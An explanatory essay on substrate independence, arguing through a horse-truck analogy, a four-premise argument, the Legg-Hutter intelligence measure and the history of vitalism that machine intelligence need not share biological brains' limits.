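# Substrate independence: whether machine intelligence must share the limits of biological brains

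## What the argument claims, and the comparison of a horse with a truck

Substrate independence is the idea that a mind or a computation depends on how a process is organised, not on the material it runs on. Philosophers call that material the substrate, which is living nerve cells in a brain and silicon chips in a computer. The idea comes up in debates over how capable artificial intelligence (AI) could become. According to a well-known argument, the limits of human brains come from their being biological organs, so a fully developed AI need not have the same limits. People may expect machines to share these limits because human brains are the only known example of human-level general intelligence.

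People often illustrate the argument by comparing a horse with a truck. Both haul loads, and engineers rate both in horsepower, a unit that James Watt fixed in the eighteenth century to compare steam engines with horses. One horsepower is about 746 watts, slightly more than a horse can sustain through a working day, though a horse can produce several times as much in a short burst. A heavy truck's engine delivers several hundred horsepower. Suppose a truck with a 500-horsepower (373-kilowatt) engine and a total mass of 36 tonnes is climbing a five per cent slope. Ignoring friction, air resistance and gearbox losses, each metre of road takes about 17,600 joules, so the engine can move the truck at about 21 metres per second. One horse, using whatever pulleys it needed, would move the same load at about four centimetres per second.

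Work in physics is force times distance, whether the force comes from a horse's muscles or a diesel engine. Studying a horse's tendons therefore doesn't show how much a truck can pull. A truck has limits too, but they come from its tyres, cooling and fuel, and an engineer finds them by looking at trucks. Some facts do carry over, since a given load on a given slope takes the same force to pull in either case. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar allowance in *The Same Work Can Be Done in Many Different Ways*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare birds with planes and human arms with robot arms, and grant that a bird can teach an engineer something about aerodynamics, though flapping and light bones don't carry over to planes. They add that someone who had seen only human arms might wrongly expect a robot arm to bleed.

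A horse is better than a truck at many things other than hauling. It can feed itself from a field, heal its own wounds, reproduce, and cross ground where a truck would sink or tip over. The comparison covers only hauling, so anyone who applies it to brains has to specify which task they mean.

An essay from Galois, a computer-science research company, makes a similar comparison. Much of it lists ways in which brains differ from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For instance, single neurons can solve logic problems that the simple units of an artificial network cannot, and the networks leave out glial cells, which make up much of the brain and seem to take part in learning. The essay then concedes that these differences may not matter, since automobiles took over the functions of horses and their engineers probably did not obsess over horse physiology. It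 still concludes that theories of how neural circuits support intelligence are essential to building general AI. Carmakers already knew what pulling a cart involved, and it is fair to doubt that anyone knows as much about thinking. But that doubt concerns how soon machines will reach general intelligence and by what route, and the comparison of a horse with a truck does not address either question.

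### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a matter of performance: what a system can predict, solve and achieve across many situations.
2. Brains achieve this performance by physical processes, with no further ingredient.
3. Other materials can carry the same organisation, or a different organisation can do the same work.
4. The brain's limits come from its biology and its history, which engineered systems need not share.

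Conclusion: mature artificial intelligence need not stop at the limits of human intellectual performance.

"Mature" means close to the limits of engineering and physics, not merely the best available in a given year. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam wagon, built around 1770, moved at about walking pace, and a sceptic who judged all road vehicles by it would have concluded that horses were better.

Premise 1 sets the subject of the argument, and people who hold that only a living thing can count as intelligent reject the argument there. Premise 2 treats the brain as an existence proof, because if ordinary physical processes inside a skull produce intelligence, then physics permits intelligence. Vitalism, the doctrine that living things work by a special force absent from other matter, denies this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*,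 arguing that brains consist of parts and that people can in principle understand those parts and build computers that do the same things. Premise 3 gives two alternatives, and the argument needs only one of them to be true. Premise 4 concerns limits such as slow nerve cells and the size of the skull, and it extends the argument to intelligence above the human level.

Premise 4 removes a reason for expecting machines to be limited to human ability, but it does not by itself show that their own limits are higher. A truck with a half-horsepower engine would share none of the horse's biological limits and would still haul less than the horse. Concluding that machines can do better than the brain also requires evidence about what engineered systems can do.

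People often confuse three different conclusions. The weakest is that machines can be intelligent, which follows from the first three premises even if that intelligence is limited. A stronger one is that machines can match people, which requires premise 3 to hold for everything people do with their minds, including the parts that nobody yet knows how to describe. The strongest is that machines can exceed people. Intelligence Explosion argues for this by saying that there is *plenty of room above us*. On its account, human ability stopped where it did because neurons fire slowly and a skull has to fit through the birth canal, not because it had reached a natural plateau.

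"Exceed" is ambiguous. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish AIs that are superhuman in a narrow domain, as chess programs are, from AIs that outperform people in all domains. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns against inferring the broad kind from the narrow kind. On its nonlinear model of AI intelligence, an excellent result on one type of task, such as an IQ test, does not justify assuming broad capacities. Likewise, errors alone do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

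Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, objects to ranking intelligences at all. He argues that intelligence is a complex of many types of cognition, and that nobody has evidence of a single scale that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus. This is a good objection to calling a machine ten times smarter than a person, but it does not apply to a comparison made task by task. If one system does better than another at every task on a list, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. That condition is demanding, and a truck that beats a horse on the road but loses to it in a bog does not meet it.

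Finally, "need not" makes the conclusion a claim about what is possible, not a forecast of when or whether anyone will build such a system. It would still be true if money ran out, governments forbade the work, or the engineering proved too hard for everyone who tried it. Yudkowsky and Soares combine possibility with a forecast when they move from "the brain does it" to "physics allows it" and then to "engineers can probably eventually invent" such a machine. Premise 2 implies that physics allows it, but the claim about engineers is a forecast based on their record with earlier mysteries. A reader can accept the possibility without accepting the forecast. To refute the possibility, a critic would have to find something that human-level performance requires and that only biology can supply.

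### A truck is not a horse in steel

Premise 3 draws on two ideas from the philosophy of mind, functionalism and multiple realisability. Functionalism identifies a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that bodily damage causes and that leads to wincing, complaint and efforts to get away. If that is all pain is, creatures with very different nervous systems can have it. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that they do, and that pain therefore cannot be identical with the firing of one particular kind of nerve fibre. His argument relies on multiple realisability, the thesis that the same mental state or capacity can occur in physically different systems.

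Strict substrate independence, the demanding version of the claim, holds that the same functional organisation, meaning the same pattern of causes and effects among the parts, gives the same mind in any material that can carry it. A truck does a horse's job with wheels and a gearbox instead of legs, so it does not share the horse's organisation. To copy that organisation, its makers would have had to build a steel horse, with a part for every muscle and tendon and the same reflexes connecting them.

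The comparison therefore supports a weaker thesis, the capability claim that a non-biological system can match or exceed human intellectual performance, whether or not its organisation resembles a brain's. Doubting that a steel horse would really be a horse gives no reason to doubt that a truck can do a horse's work. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of such a system. In *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it found its winning moves in a very different way from Kasparov. They conclude that even if machines could hardly copy some aspect of biological reasoning, AI might still surpass people by another method. Deep Blue, however, shows only that there is another way to win at chess. Strict substrate independence would not establish the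 capability claim by itself, because it covers only materials that can carry the brain's organisation and leaves open whether silicon is one of them.

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, draws finer distinctions. Two corkscrews of different design may both screw into the cork and pull, so they share a mechanism and differ only in their parts. A spring mousetrap and a glue mousetrap catch mice by different mechanisms, and Piccinini reserves the term "multiple realisability" for cases like this. Computers also have a property he calls medium independence, which means that even their inputs and outputs can take different physical forms, whereas a mousetrap must act on a mouse.

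Hauling is like the mousetrap in that a horse and a truck use different mechanisms but both must move a physical load, which a simulated truck cannot do. Much intellectual work is more like the computer. A program that works out a chess move has produced a real move, because the move is the same whether it is made by hand, shown on a screen or sent in a letter. In this respect, substrate independence is harder to establish for hauling than for thinking, so comparing a horse with a truck understates the case for machine intelligence.

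The separation of work from material also applies to the character of thought. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical* that an AI's thinking need not have the qualities people associate with computers, just as a person's thinking does not have the qualities of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that pass signals between nerve cells.

### Defining the work: prediction, steering and the Legg–Hutter measure

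Hauling is clearly defined as force times distance, and Premise 1 needs a comparable definition of intelligence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* bases its definition on an analogy with engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but a physicist counts them all as engines because they turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome).

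Prediction can be scored fairly objectively. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible observation and scores the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. A forecast of 80 per cent for a blue sky scores log 0.8 if the sky is blue and log 0.2 if it is not. Under this rule, nobody can raise their expected score by claiming more certainty than they have. The total score is also the same whether one asks about the sky and the wetness of the ground in one question or in two, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Steering has no single standard, because someone must first specify the system's goal; two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares give the stock market as an example of a narrow predictor and the chess program Stockfish as an example of a narrow steerer. Internally, the two have little in common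 with each other or with a brain.

A mathematical version of the idea is older. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and reduced them to a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts. It takes turns with an environment, sending an action and receiving an observation and a reward, and the reward stands in for the goal. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count and changes its guess will do better. The measure itself is

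$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
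- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the capital Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

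The weights reflect Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. A perfect result in an environment with a 10-bit description adds about a thousandth to the score, and the same result at 20 bits adds about a millionth. Breadth raises the score more than specialisation does. Legg and Hutter work out that Deep Blue would score very low because it only plays chess. It would score below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, since that program earns some reward in a great many environments.

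No symbol in the formula stands for a material. Legg and Hutter intended this because they wanted a definition that was not limited to silicon or biological neurons. They allow $\pi$ to be anything, including a human pushing buttons on a keyboard.

But the measure has serious faults. Nobody can compute the score, because nobody can compute $K$ exactly, and the choice of reference computer matters far more than it first appeared. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this with an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A reference computer that gives this environment a large weight can raise any computable policy's score close to the maximum. It can also push the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest under the original weights,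 close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".

The problem may be milder in practice. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) turned the formula into a working test by sampling random programs from one simple reference machine. The results stayed qualitatively the same under a range of minor changes to that machine, though the paper acknowledges that this is a single data point. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the weights, because almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance in the few below 100 bits almost completely determines the score.

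These faults matter most to anyone who wants to rank a person against a machine, so they bear on the claims about matching and exceeding. Legg and Hutter did not know where a human would come on their scale, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might already come higher. The faults matter less for premise 1, because although the score depends on the language chosen for describing environments, that choice has nothing to do with what the agent is made of. The formula also gives critics of the capability claim something definite to look for. If somebody proved that no feasible machine could score above a certain level, and showed that people do, then human thought would have to contain an element no computer can reproduce. Legg and Hutter knew of no such limit on machines.

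### Consciousness

Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain rather than just wincing. A definition of intelligence based on performance leaves consciousness out. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to understand "artificial intelligence" as artificial prediction and steering, not as artificial consciousness. Legg and Hutter count consciousness only to the extent that it changes measurable performance, though they say they don't deny that it exists.

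Legg and Hutter give the same answer to the philosopher John Searle. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols and so produces good answers to questions he cannot read. Searle concludes that a system can give the right answers without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if performance is identical, the missing understanding has no practical effect, and if understanding does improve performance somewhere, their measure $\Upsilon$ already includes that improvement. This reply is reasonable for people who want to know what machines can do, but it does not refute Searle or settle whether machines understand.

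An example from Ned Block shows how this position differs from functionalism. Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. A functionalist can deny that the table has a mind, because nothing inside it plays the causal roles of belief or pain. Legg and Hutter accept the table as intelligent, despite its absurd size, if it would succeed across a huge range of environments. So a person can hold premise 1 and reject functionalism, or remain undecided about it.

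Consciousness becomes relevant to the argument again if someone objects to premise 3 by claiming that human-level performance requires consciousness and that only living tissue can produce it. This objection implies that there is some intellectual task that no machine without experiences can do.

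## The vital-force view of life, and its counterpart about thought

Premise 2 is that brains work by physical processes alone. Scientists argued over the same claim about living bodies for much of the nineteenth century, and vitalists had reasons to deny it. In the eighteenth century the German naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach cut up hydras, which are small freshwater animals, and found that the missing parts grew back, as no clock's or pump's would. He inferred a "formative drive" in living matter, while admitting that the name was not an explanation. Jöns Jakob Berzelius, a founder of modern chemistry, distinguished compounds that only organisms could make from those that needed no organism, and argued that a regulating force must maintain the functions of living matter. Johannes Müller, who wrote the leading physiology textbook of the mid-nineteenth century, analysed blood and lymph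 chemically and still thought that a soul made each organism an indivisible whole.

### Kelvin and the power to direct matter

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares use the physicist Lord Kelvin as their example of a vitalist. Kelvin, who helped found thermodynamics (the science of heat and work), wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry" attempted so far. His two examples were human free will and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed.

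The passage Yudkowsky and Soares quote begins with a separate claim about physics, that the animal body probably does not act as a thermodynamic engine. They treat this as part of the same mystical outlook, but Kelvin was right. A thermodynamic engine turns heat into work, and the largest share of the heat it can convert is 1 − T₂/T₁, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, measured from absolute zero. Human muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work. To do that as a heat engine with its cold end at body temperature (310 kelvins), a muscle would need a hot end at about 413 kelvins, or 140°C. Kelvin had concluded in 1852 that the chemical forces in food produce movement without turning into heat first, probably by electrical means. He also worked out that an animal should be slightly cooler walking uphill than downhill, if it did not also breathe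 harder.

In the same year Kelvin published *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy*, in which he wrote that mechanical energy everywhere tends to run down into less usable forms, and that living matter is probably no exception. So he believed that life directs particles whose energy comes from food, but does not create energy. His evidence was that people are conscious of moving their own bodies at will.

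Kelvin still held this view at 78. In May 1903 he told a meeting at University College London that modern biologists were coming back to "a vital principle", a remark that Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (If Anyone Builds It). Angry letters to the London *Times* followed, which the Auckland Star summarised in an editorial, *Life and Natural Law* (1903). The director of Kew Gardens complained that Kelvin was wiping out everything Darwin had won. The physiologist John Burdon-Sanderson replied that Hermann von Helmholtz had already given "the deathblow" to the idea that life has laws of its own. The Auckland Star declined to choose a theory but called Kelvin's critics dogmatic, arguing that people knew very little about mind or matter and should suspend judgement.

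### Driesch's sea urchins

Hans Driesch had a better argument than Kelvin's, based on an experiment that gave the opposite of the result he expected. In 1888 Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that each cell's future is already fixed at that stage, independently of the other cell. According to Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development*, Driesch agreed with Roux and set out in 1891 to confirm the result in sea urchins, by separating the two cells instead of killing one.

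Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos in a little seawater and shook them hard for about five minutes. This freed only about ten cells at a time, so he repeated it until he had about fifty. Thirty survived the first few divisions, and at that stage they looked like half-embryos. He went to bed expecting half-larvae in the morning, but found complete larvae, smaller than normal. Kearl adds that Jesse McClendon got the same result with frogs in 1910, which suggests that the dead cell Roux had left in place stopped the living one from forming a whole embryo.

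Driesch then tested whether the cells' nuclei carried different instructions. Oxford University Press' *Further Development 2.2*, a textbook supplement, describes how he gently pressed embryos between two glass plates in 1893, so that the third division ran vertically instead of horizontally. This sent nuclei into parts of the embryo where they would not usually have gone, but the larvae still developed normally.

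He found similar behaviour in adult animals. *Tubularia*, a relative of the jellyfish, grows a new head wherever one cuts its stem, and on a very short piece of stem the head is smaller. The sea squirt *Clavellina* was stranger still. Its gill region, cut away from the rest, can shrink into a plain white ball and then rebuild itself as a complete tiny sea squirt. If Driesch first cut the gill region in two, in any direction, each piece that survived could do the same. He summed up such cases in a formula:

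$$p.v.(X) = f(s, l, E)$$

- $p.v.(X)$ is the "prospective value" of a part $X$, meaning what that part will actually become.
- $s$ is the absolute size of the piece of tissue.
- $l$ is the position of $X$ relative to fixed points in the piece.
- $E$ is a constant for the species, which includes the normal proportions of its body.

The dispute was over what $E$ could be. Driesch first considered a machine, which he defined broadly as any arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a characteristic effect. He granted that such a machine could explain undisturbed development. But any large enough piece of these tissues forms a whole, so every piece would have to contain the complete machine. Because the pieces overlap, the same speck of tissue would have to be the left end of one machine, the middle of another and the right end of a third. It would also have to play these parts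 in machines of many sizes at once, since pieces of many sizes form wholes. Driesch thought this absurd. He also rejected a purely chemical explanation, because the bones of a hand are made of the same material but have different shapes. He concluded that $E$ was a non-mechanical agent, which he called entelechy, a term from Aristotle.

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson proposed something vaguer, an *élan vital* or vital impetus behind evolution and the growth of organisms. The biologist Julian Huxley remarked in 1926 that one might as well explain a railway engine by its *élan locomotif*. That retort works better against Bergson than against Driesch, who had said exactly what a machine would have to do and why he thought none could. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr thought it unhistorical to ridicule the vitalists, because treating organisms simply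 as machines could not solve the problems they raised.

### What undid vitalism

Chemistry textbooks usually begin with Friedrich Wöhler, who in 1828 combined cyanic acid with ammonia and obtained urea, a component of urine. The intermediate salt, ammonium cyanate, contains the same atoms as urea in a different arrangement, so the step that was supposed to need an animal only required rearranging atoms. The story that this experiment immediately ended vitalism is largely a legend, which the historian Peter Ramberg traces to a popular history of chemistry from 1931. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a note to If Anyone Builds It that some historians give urea a small part in vitalism's decline. Vitalists could also object that urea is a waste product, and that chemists of the time made their cyanates from animal remains such as horn and blood. Hermann Kolbe answered the second objection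 in the 1840s by making acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from plainly mineral starting materials.

Helmholtz's objection to the vital force came from physics. In 1847 he argued that energy is conserved in every natural process, partly on the grounds that an animal whose vital force produced heat or work from nothing would be a perpetual-motion machine. Max Rubner tested the idea on dogs in the early 1890s. He kept them for days in a calorimeter, a chamber that measures the heat an animal gives off, and calculated from their food and waste how much heat the same chemical reactions would release outside a body. The two figures agreed to within about one per cent, so a vital force, if there was one, added very little energy.

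Helmholtz's other experiment was more relevant to thought. His former teacher, Müller, had supposed that nerve signals travel too fast to time. In 1850 Helmholtz took a frog's calf muscle with its nerve attached, gave the nerve an electric shock near the muscle and then another a few centimetres further away, and measured the delay before each twitch. The delay was one or two thousandths of a second longer for the more distant shock. Dividing the extra distance by the extra time gave a speed of roughly 27 metres per second, less than a tenth of the speed of sound in air. The nerve signal that carries a decision to the hand therefore moves at the pace of a fairly slow physical process.

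Fermentation was the next process to be explained without a vital force. Louis Pasteur had found that sugar turned into alcohol only where living yeast was at work, and he called fermentation a vital action. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand until the cells broke, pressed out the juice and added sugar. The juice contained no living cells, but it still produced alcohol and carbon dioxide. Enzymes, proteins that speed up particular chemical reactions, were responsible. Living yeast had made those enzymes, so a vitalist could still argue that making them required a vital force.

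None of this counted against Kelvin's or Driesch's version of vitalism, because both men accepted that energy is conserved and said that the vital agent directs matter without powering it. To answer them, biologists had to explain what directs matter in living things, which took several more decades.

Part of the answer to Driesch is that nearly every cell carries a complete copy of the organism's genes. This makes his strange machine, whole in each of its parts, fairly ordinary. A library that keeps a full set of its building plans in every room still has the plans after half of it is knocked down. Driesch's experiment with the glass plates fits this well, since nuclei with the same contents are interchangeable.

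The cells also have to find out where they are, and a simple model of diffusion shows how they could. Suppose that cells at one end of a tissue release a chemical and cells at the other end destroy it. Once the flow has settled down, its concentration is

$$c(x) = c_0\left(1 - \frac{x}{L}\right)$$

where $c_0$ is the concentration at the source, $x$ is the distance from the source and $L$ is the length of the tissue. A cell a third of the way along always meets two-thirds of $c_0$, whether the tissue is long or short. If cells switch on different genes at different concentrations, a short piece will make a small whole with the right proportions. The model gives Driesch his $s$ (the length $L$) and his $l$ (the ratio $x/L$), and the genes take over the role of $E$.

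Driesch had come close to this. He considered whether a substance seeping in from the two cut ends of a *Tubularia* stem might organise what lay between. He rejected the idea because he assumed that the two ends would act independently, which would produce two ends of normal size with nothing in the middle. In the diffusion model, however, the concentration at every point depends on both ends. Real embryos are much more complicated than the equation and use many interacting signals, but a single counterexample is enough to refute a proof that no machine could do the job.

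His observations also had limits. The first two divisions of a sea-urchin egg run from top to bottom, so each of the first cells inherits material from both ends. Later embryologists who cut slightly older embryos across the middle found that the top half usually became only a hollow ball of cells. A chemical method could also replace the shaking. Hörstadius, in *Isolation and Transplantation Experiments*, reports the discovery that embryonic cells separate more easily in seawater without calcium, because the contact between them loosens.

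### An extra ingredient in thought

Vitalism has a counterpart about thought: the claim that brains contain an ingredient that no arrangement of non-living parts could supply. If that is true and human-level performance depends on the ingredient, premise 2 fails and the brain no longer shows that ordinary physics permits intelligence.

Some people take the ingredient to be a soul or mind that is not physical but acts on the brain. Philosophers call this view interactionist dualism and associate it with René Descartes. Others take it to be an essence in living nerve tissue, beyond what chemistry and physics describe, which is vitalism applied only to the brain. Searle and the neuroscientist Anil Seth hold neither view, since they tie the mind to biology without any special force. The proposal that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can calculate is also different from both.

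The usual argument against both kinds of ingredient relies on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a mathematician writes down a proof, her hand moves because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerve signals reach them, and the signals come from other nerve cells. If closure holds, we can trace this chain back without finding a step that needs a non-physical cause. A non-physical thought could then move her hand only if the movement had two complete causes, and it would be very odd if that were true of everything anyone did. So either the thought is itself a physical process, or it makes no difference to the writing.

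Which of these is right does not matter for premise 2, because the proof appears on the page either way. The same reasoning applies to an essence in the tissue. If the essence changes how atoms move, careful measurements of nerve cells should show movements that chemistry does not predict. If it changes nothing, the cells would perform just as well without it.

A dualist can reply that causal closure is an assumption. Nobody has traced every event in a working human brain. Conservation of energy does not prove closure, because energy is conserved only in a system that nothing outside acts on, and the dualist denies that the brain is such a system. Rubner's measurements don't prove it either, because a soul that only had to affect a few nerve cells could do so with far less than one per cent of the body's energy. If quantum events are partly random, a soul might influence them without adding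 any energy.

This reply is logically sound, so the case for closure has to rest on evidence. Physiologists have looked inside nerve cells for about a century and have not found an effect that needed a non-physical cause. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley measured the electric currents that pass through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre, and used them to calculate how fast an impulse should travel. Their answer was 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 measured in a real fibre. The gap is about the size expected from a simplified model and imperfect measurements. A dualist may answer that a squid's nerve in a dish has no soul, and that the soul's influence would appear only in a whole human brain. But strokes, alcohol and anaesthetics change how well people reason, often in specific ways, so the tissue must do much of the reasoning, and the soul is left to account only for what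 nobody has yet explained, as happened with the vital force after Buchner.

Dualism alone also does not refute the capability claim. A dualist must add that a machine could never have a soul, or that a machine without one could never do the same work. Alan Turing addressed the first of these claims in 1950, when he discussed the objection that God gives souls only to people. He replied that this seemed to limit what an omnipotent God could do.

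### The argument from past mysteries

Most people who doubt premise 2 do so because they find it hard to believe that something as remarkable as thinking could come from parts as dull as cells, let alone transistors, not because they have a worked-out theory of the soul. In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the mystery of a phenomenon is a fact about the people who do not yet understand it, just as not knowing how a hidden coin landed is a fact about the person who cannot see it, not about the coin. Kelvin had never seen an X-ray image of DNA or the sliding fibres in a muscle, so he had no idea how a body could work, and he mistook his own bafflement for a property of bodies.

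They add a historical argument. Fire, the stars, the chemistry of life and skill at chess all once seemed beyond explanation, but people later explained each in terms of ordinary parts. They say this record looks less impressive than it should because people who grow up after a phenomenon has been explained find it obvious. As a recent example, they mention sceptics who, about a decade ago, accepted that machines could play chess but doubted that they could make art or poetry. They cite research in which people preferred pictures made by AI.

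If Anyone Builds It supports the same conclusion without relying on the record. Fire, unlike last week's lottery numbers, behaves in similar ways in many places, which suggests a common process behind it. Human intelligence is similarly regular. Bees can build hives but not dams, while more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them design nuclear reactors. Evolution did not first have to add a brain region for building reactors. So human intelligence involves a general process, which people can hope to understand.

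The coin example shows only that bafflement is not evidence of an extra ingredient. There could still be one, since people can be ignorant of strange things as well as ordinary ones. The case against an extra ingredient therefore also relies on the record of past successes, and because this is an induction, its conclusion is at most probable. The induction also depends on a fair count. A list of solved mysteries leaves out problems that have resisted explanation for centuries, such as why anything exists at all. Consciousness, the case that many people most want to know about, cannot count on either side until someone explains it. The successes are also not fully independent, since fire, fermentation and the making of urea are all chemistry and should count as fewer than three separate successes.

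Another objection to the count is that physicists solved some mysteries only after adding to their list of basic ingredients. Kelvin, for example, calculated that the Sun could not have been shining for much more than a hundred million years, because no energy source he knew of would last longer. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old and runs on nuclear fusion, which was unknown when he made the calculation. Someone who had insisted that the Sun must contain an unknown ingredient would have been right. But the ingredient was not unique to the Sun, and physicists have since produced fusion on Earth. So even if brains rely on something missing from today's physics, that would be no reason to think that only brains can use it. The past cases support this weaker conclusion better than they support the claim that current physics is complete.

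The record also can't be used to predict when an explanation of thought will arrive. The argument is qualified throughout with "in principle", and If Anyone Builds It concedes that some mysteries take hundreds of years to solve. Wöhler made urea in 1828, and 125 years passed before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. But engineers may not have to wait for an explanation, just as brewers made beer for thousands of years before Buchner's work on fermentation. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that recent progress in AI came from "growing" systems by training them on data, and that attempts to understand intelligence had mostly stalled.

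### Functions and experience

The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that the puzzle of consciousness differs from the puzzle of life. Vitalists doubted that a physical mechanism could do what living things do, such as grow, heal, reproduce and keep themselves going. These are functions, so the doubt was resolved once biologists showed how a mechanism performs them. But even if neuroscientists completely explained how a brain detects damage, pulls the hand away and remembers to avoid the stove, someone could still ask why all this is accompanied by a feeling of pain. Describing another mechanism would not obviously answer that question, because it is not about how a task gets done.

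Chalmers's description fits Driesch well, since his whole case was that no machine could regenerate a body. It also fits most of what Kelvin said, although Kelvin's evidence for the directing power was his own experience of willing. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, was not convinced. He imagined a vitalist who accepts every explanation of growth, healing and reproduction, then complains that life itself is still missing. Nobody would take that complaint seriously today, and Dennett suspected that the remaining question about experience would one day look just as confused. He may be right, but that question, unlike the vitalists', is still in dispute.

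Intelligence, as premise 1 defines it, falls on the same side of Chalmers's line as growth and healing, because predicting, solving problems and reaching goals are all things that a system does. The claim that no mere mechanism could do them is the kind of claim Driesch made, and the defeat of vitalism is good evidence against it. The same history is much weaker evidence against the claim that no mere mechanism could feel anything. Chalmers doubts that physics can explain experience, but he expects ordinary neuroscience to explain how brains discriminate, remember, report and control behaviour, and premise 2 is only about those abilities.

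## Whether another material can carry the brain's organisation

According to the first half of premise 3, some other material could carry a brain's organisation. The modern case for this goes back to 1943, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as logical switches. Their idealised neuron is either on or off at each tick of a clock. It fires if the number of excitatory inputs that are on reaches a threshold and no inhibitory input is on. With two excitatory inputs, a threshold of two gives AND (the cell fires only if both inputs are on), and a threshold of one gives OR. A cell with a constant excitatory input and one inhibitory input gives NOT. AND, OR and NOT are enough to build any finite table of true-or-false rules, so networks of such cells can do any finite logical task. Networks of relays or transistors can do the same.

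This result is about switches and does not settle the question for brains, because real neurons are not switches of this kind. They respond to the timing of their inputs and to many different chemicals, and their connections change with use.

Alan Turing had already found a more general result in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, following a finite table of rules. Turing showed that a universal machine can do the work of any other Turing machine if that machine's table is written on its tape. Two universal machines built from different materials can therefore compute the same things, given enough time and tape. They differ only in practical matters such as speed and energy use.

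Putnam's argument for multiple realisability grew out of the idea that the same table of rules can govern cogs, transistors or a room full of clerks. He proposed that mental states are like the states in such a table. He supported this with the example of the octopus, which seems to feel pain even though its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line had much of a brain. The two lines are unlikely to have arrived at the same physical and chemical state, so what their pains have in common is probably their causes and effects.

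Putnam's argument is sensible, and his animals suggest that different arrangements of neurons can do similar jobs. But all of them use neurons, and the neurons of octopuses and people use many of the same chemicals. Extending the conclusion to silicon therefore requires a further claim about physics.

### From computable physics to a computable brain

The further claim is that a computer can calculate what any physical system will do, as precisely as the purpose requires. If that is true and the brain is a physical system, a computer can calculate which signals a brain would send to the body's muscles and send them itself.

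A standard simplified model of a neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, shows what such a calculation involves:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I$$

- $V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting value.
- $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how fast the voltage leaks away.
- $I$ is the current arriving from other cells, and $R$ is the membrane's resistance.

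When $V$ reaches a threshold, the cell fires and $V$ drops back. A digital computer cannot follow $V$ continuously, so it calculates $V$ in small time steps. Suppose a cell with a time constant of 20 milliseconds starts 10 millivolts above rest and receives no input. After 20 milliseconds, the exact value of $V$ is 3.68 millivolts above rest. Steps of one millisecond give 3.58, and steps of a tenth of a millisecond give 3.67. Making the steps ten times shorter cuts the error about tenfold but takes ten times as many calculations.

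The copy does not have to be perfect. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, often fail to pass on a signal, so a brain would not do exactly the same thing twice even in identical circumstances. A simulation will soon diverge from the particular brain it started from, as a weather forecast diverges from the weather, but it can still do the kind of thing that brain might have done, which is all that intellectual performance requires.

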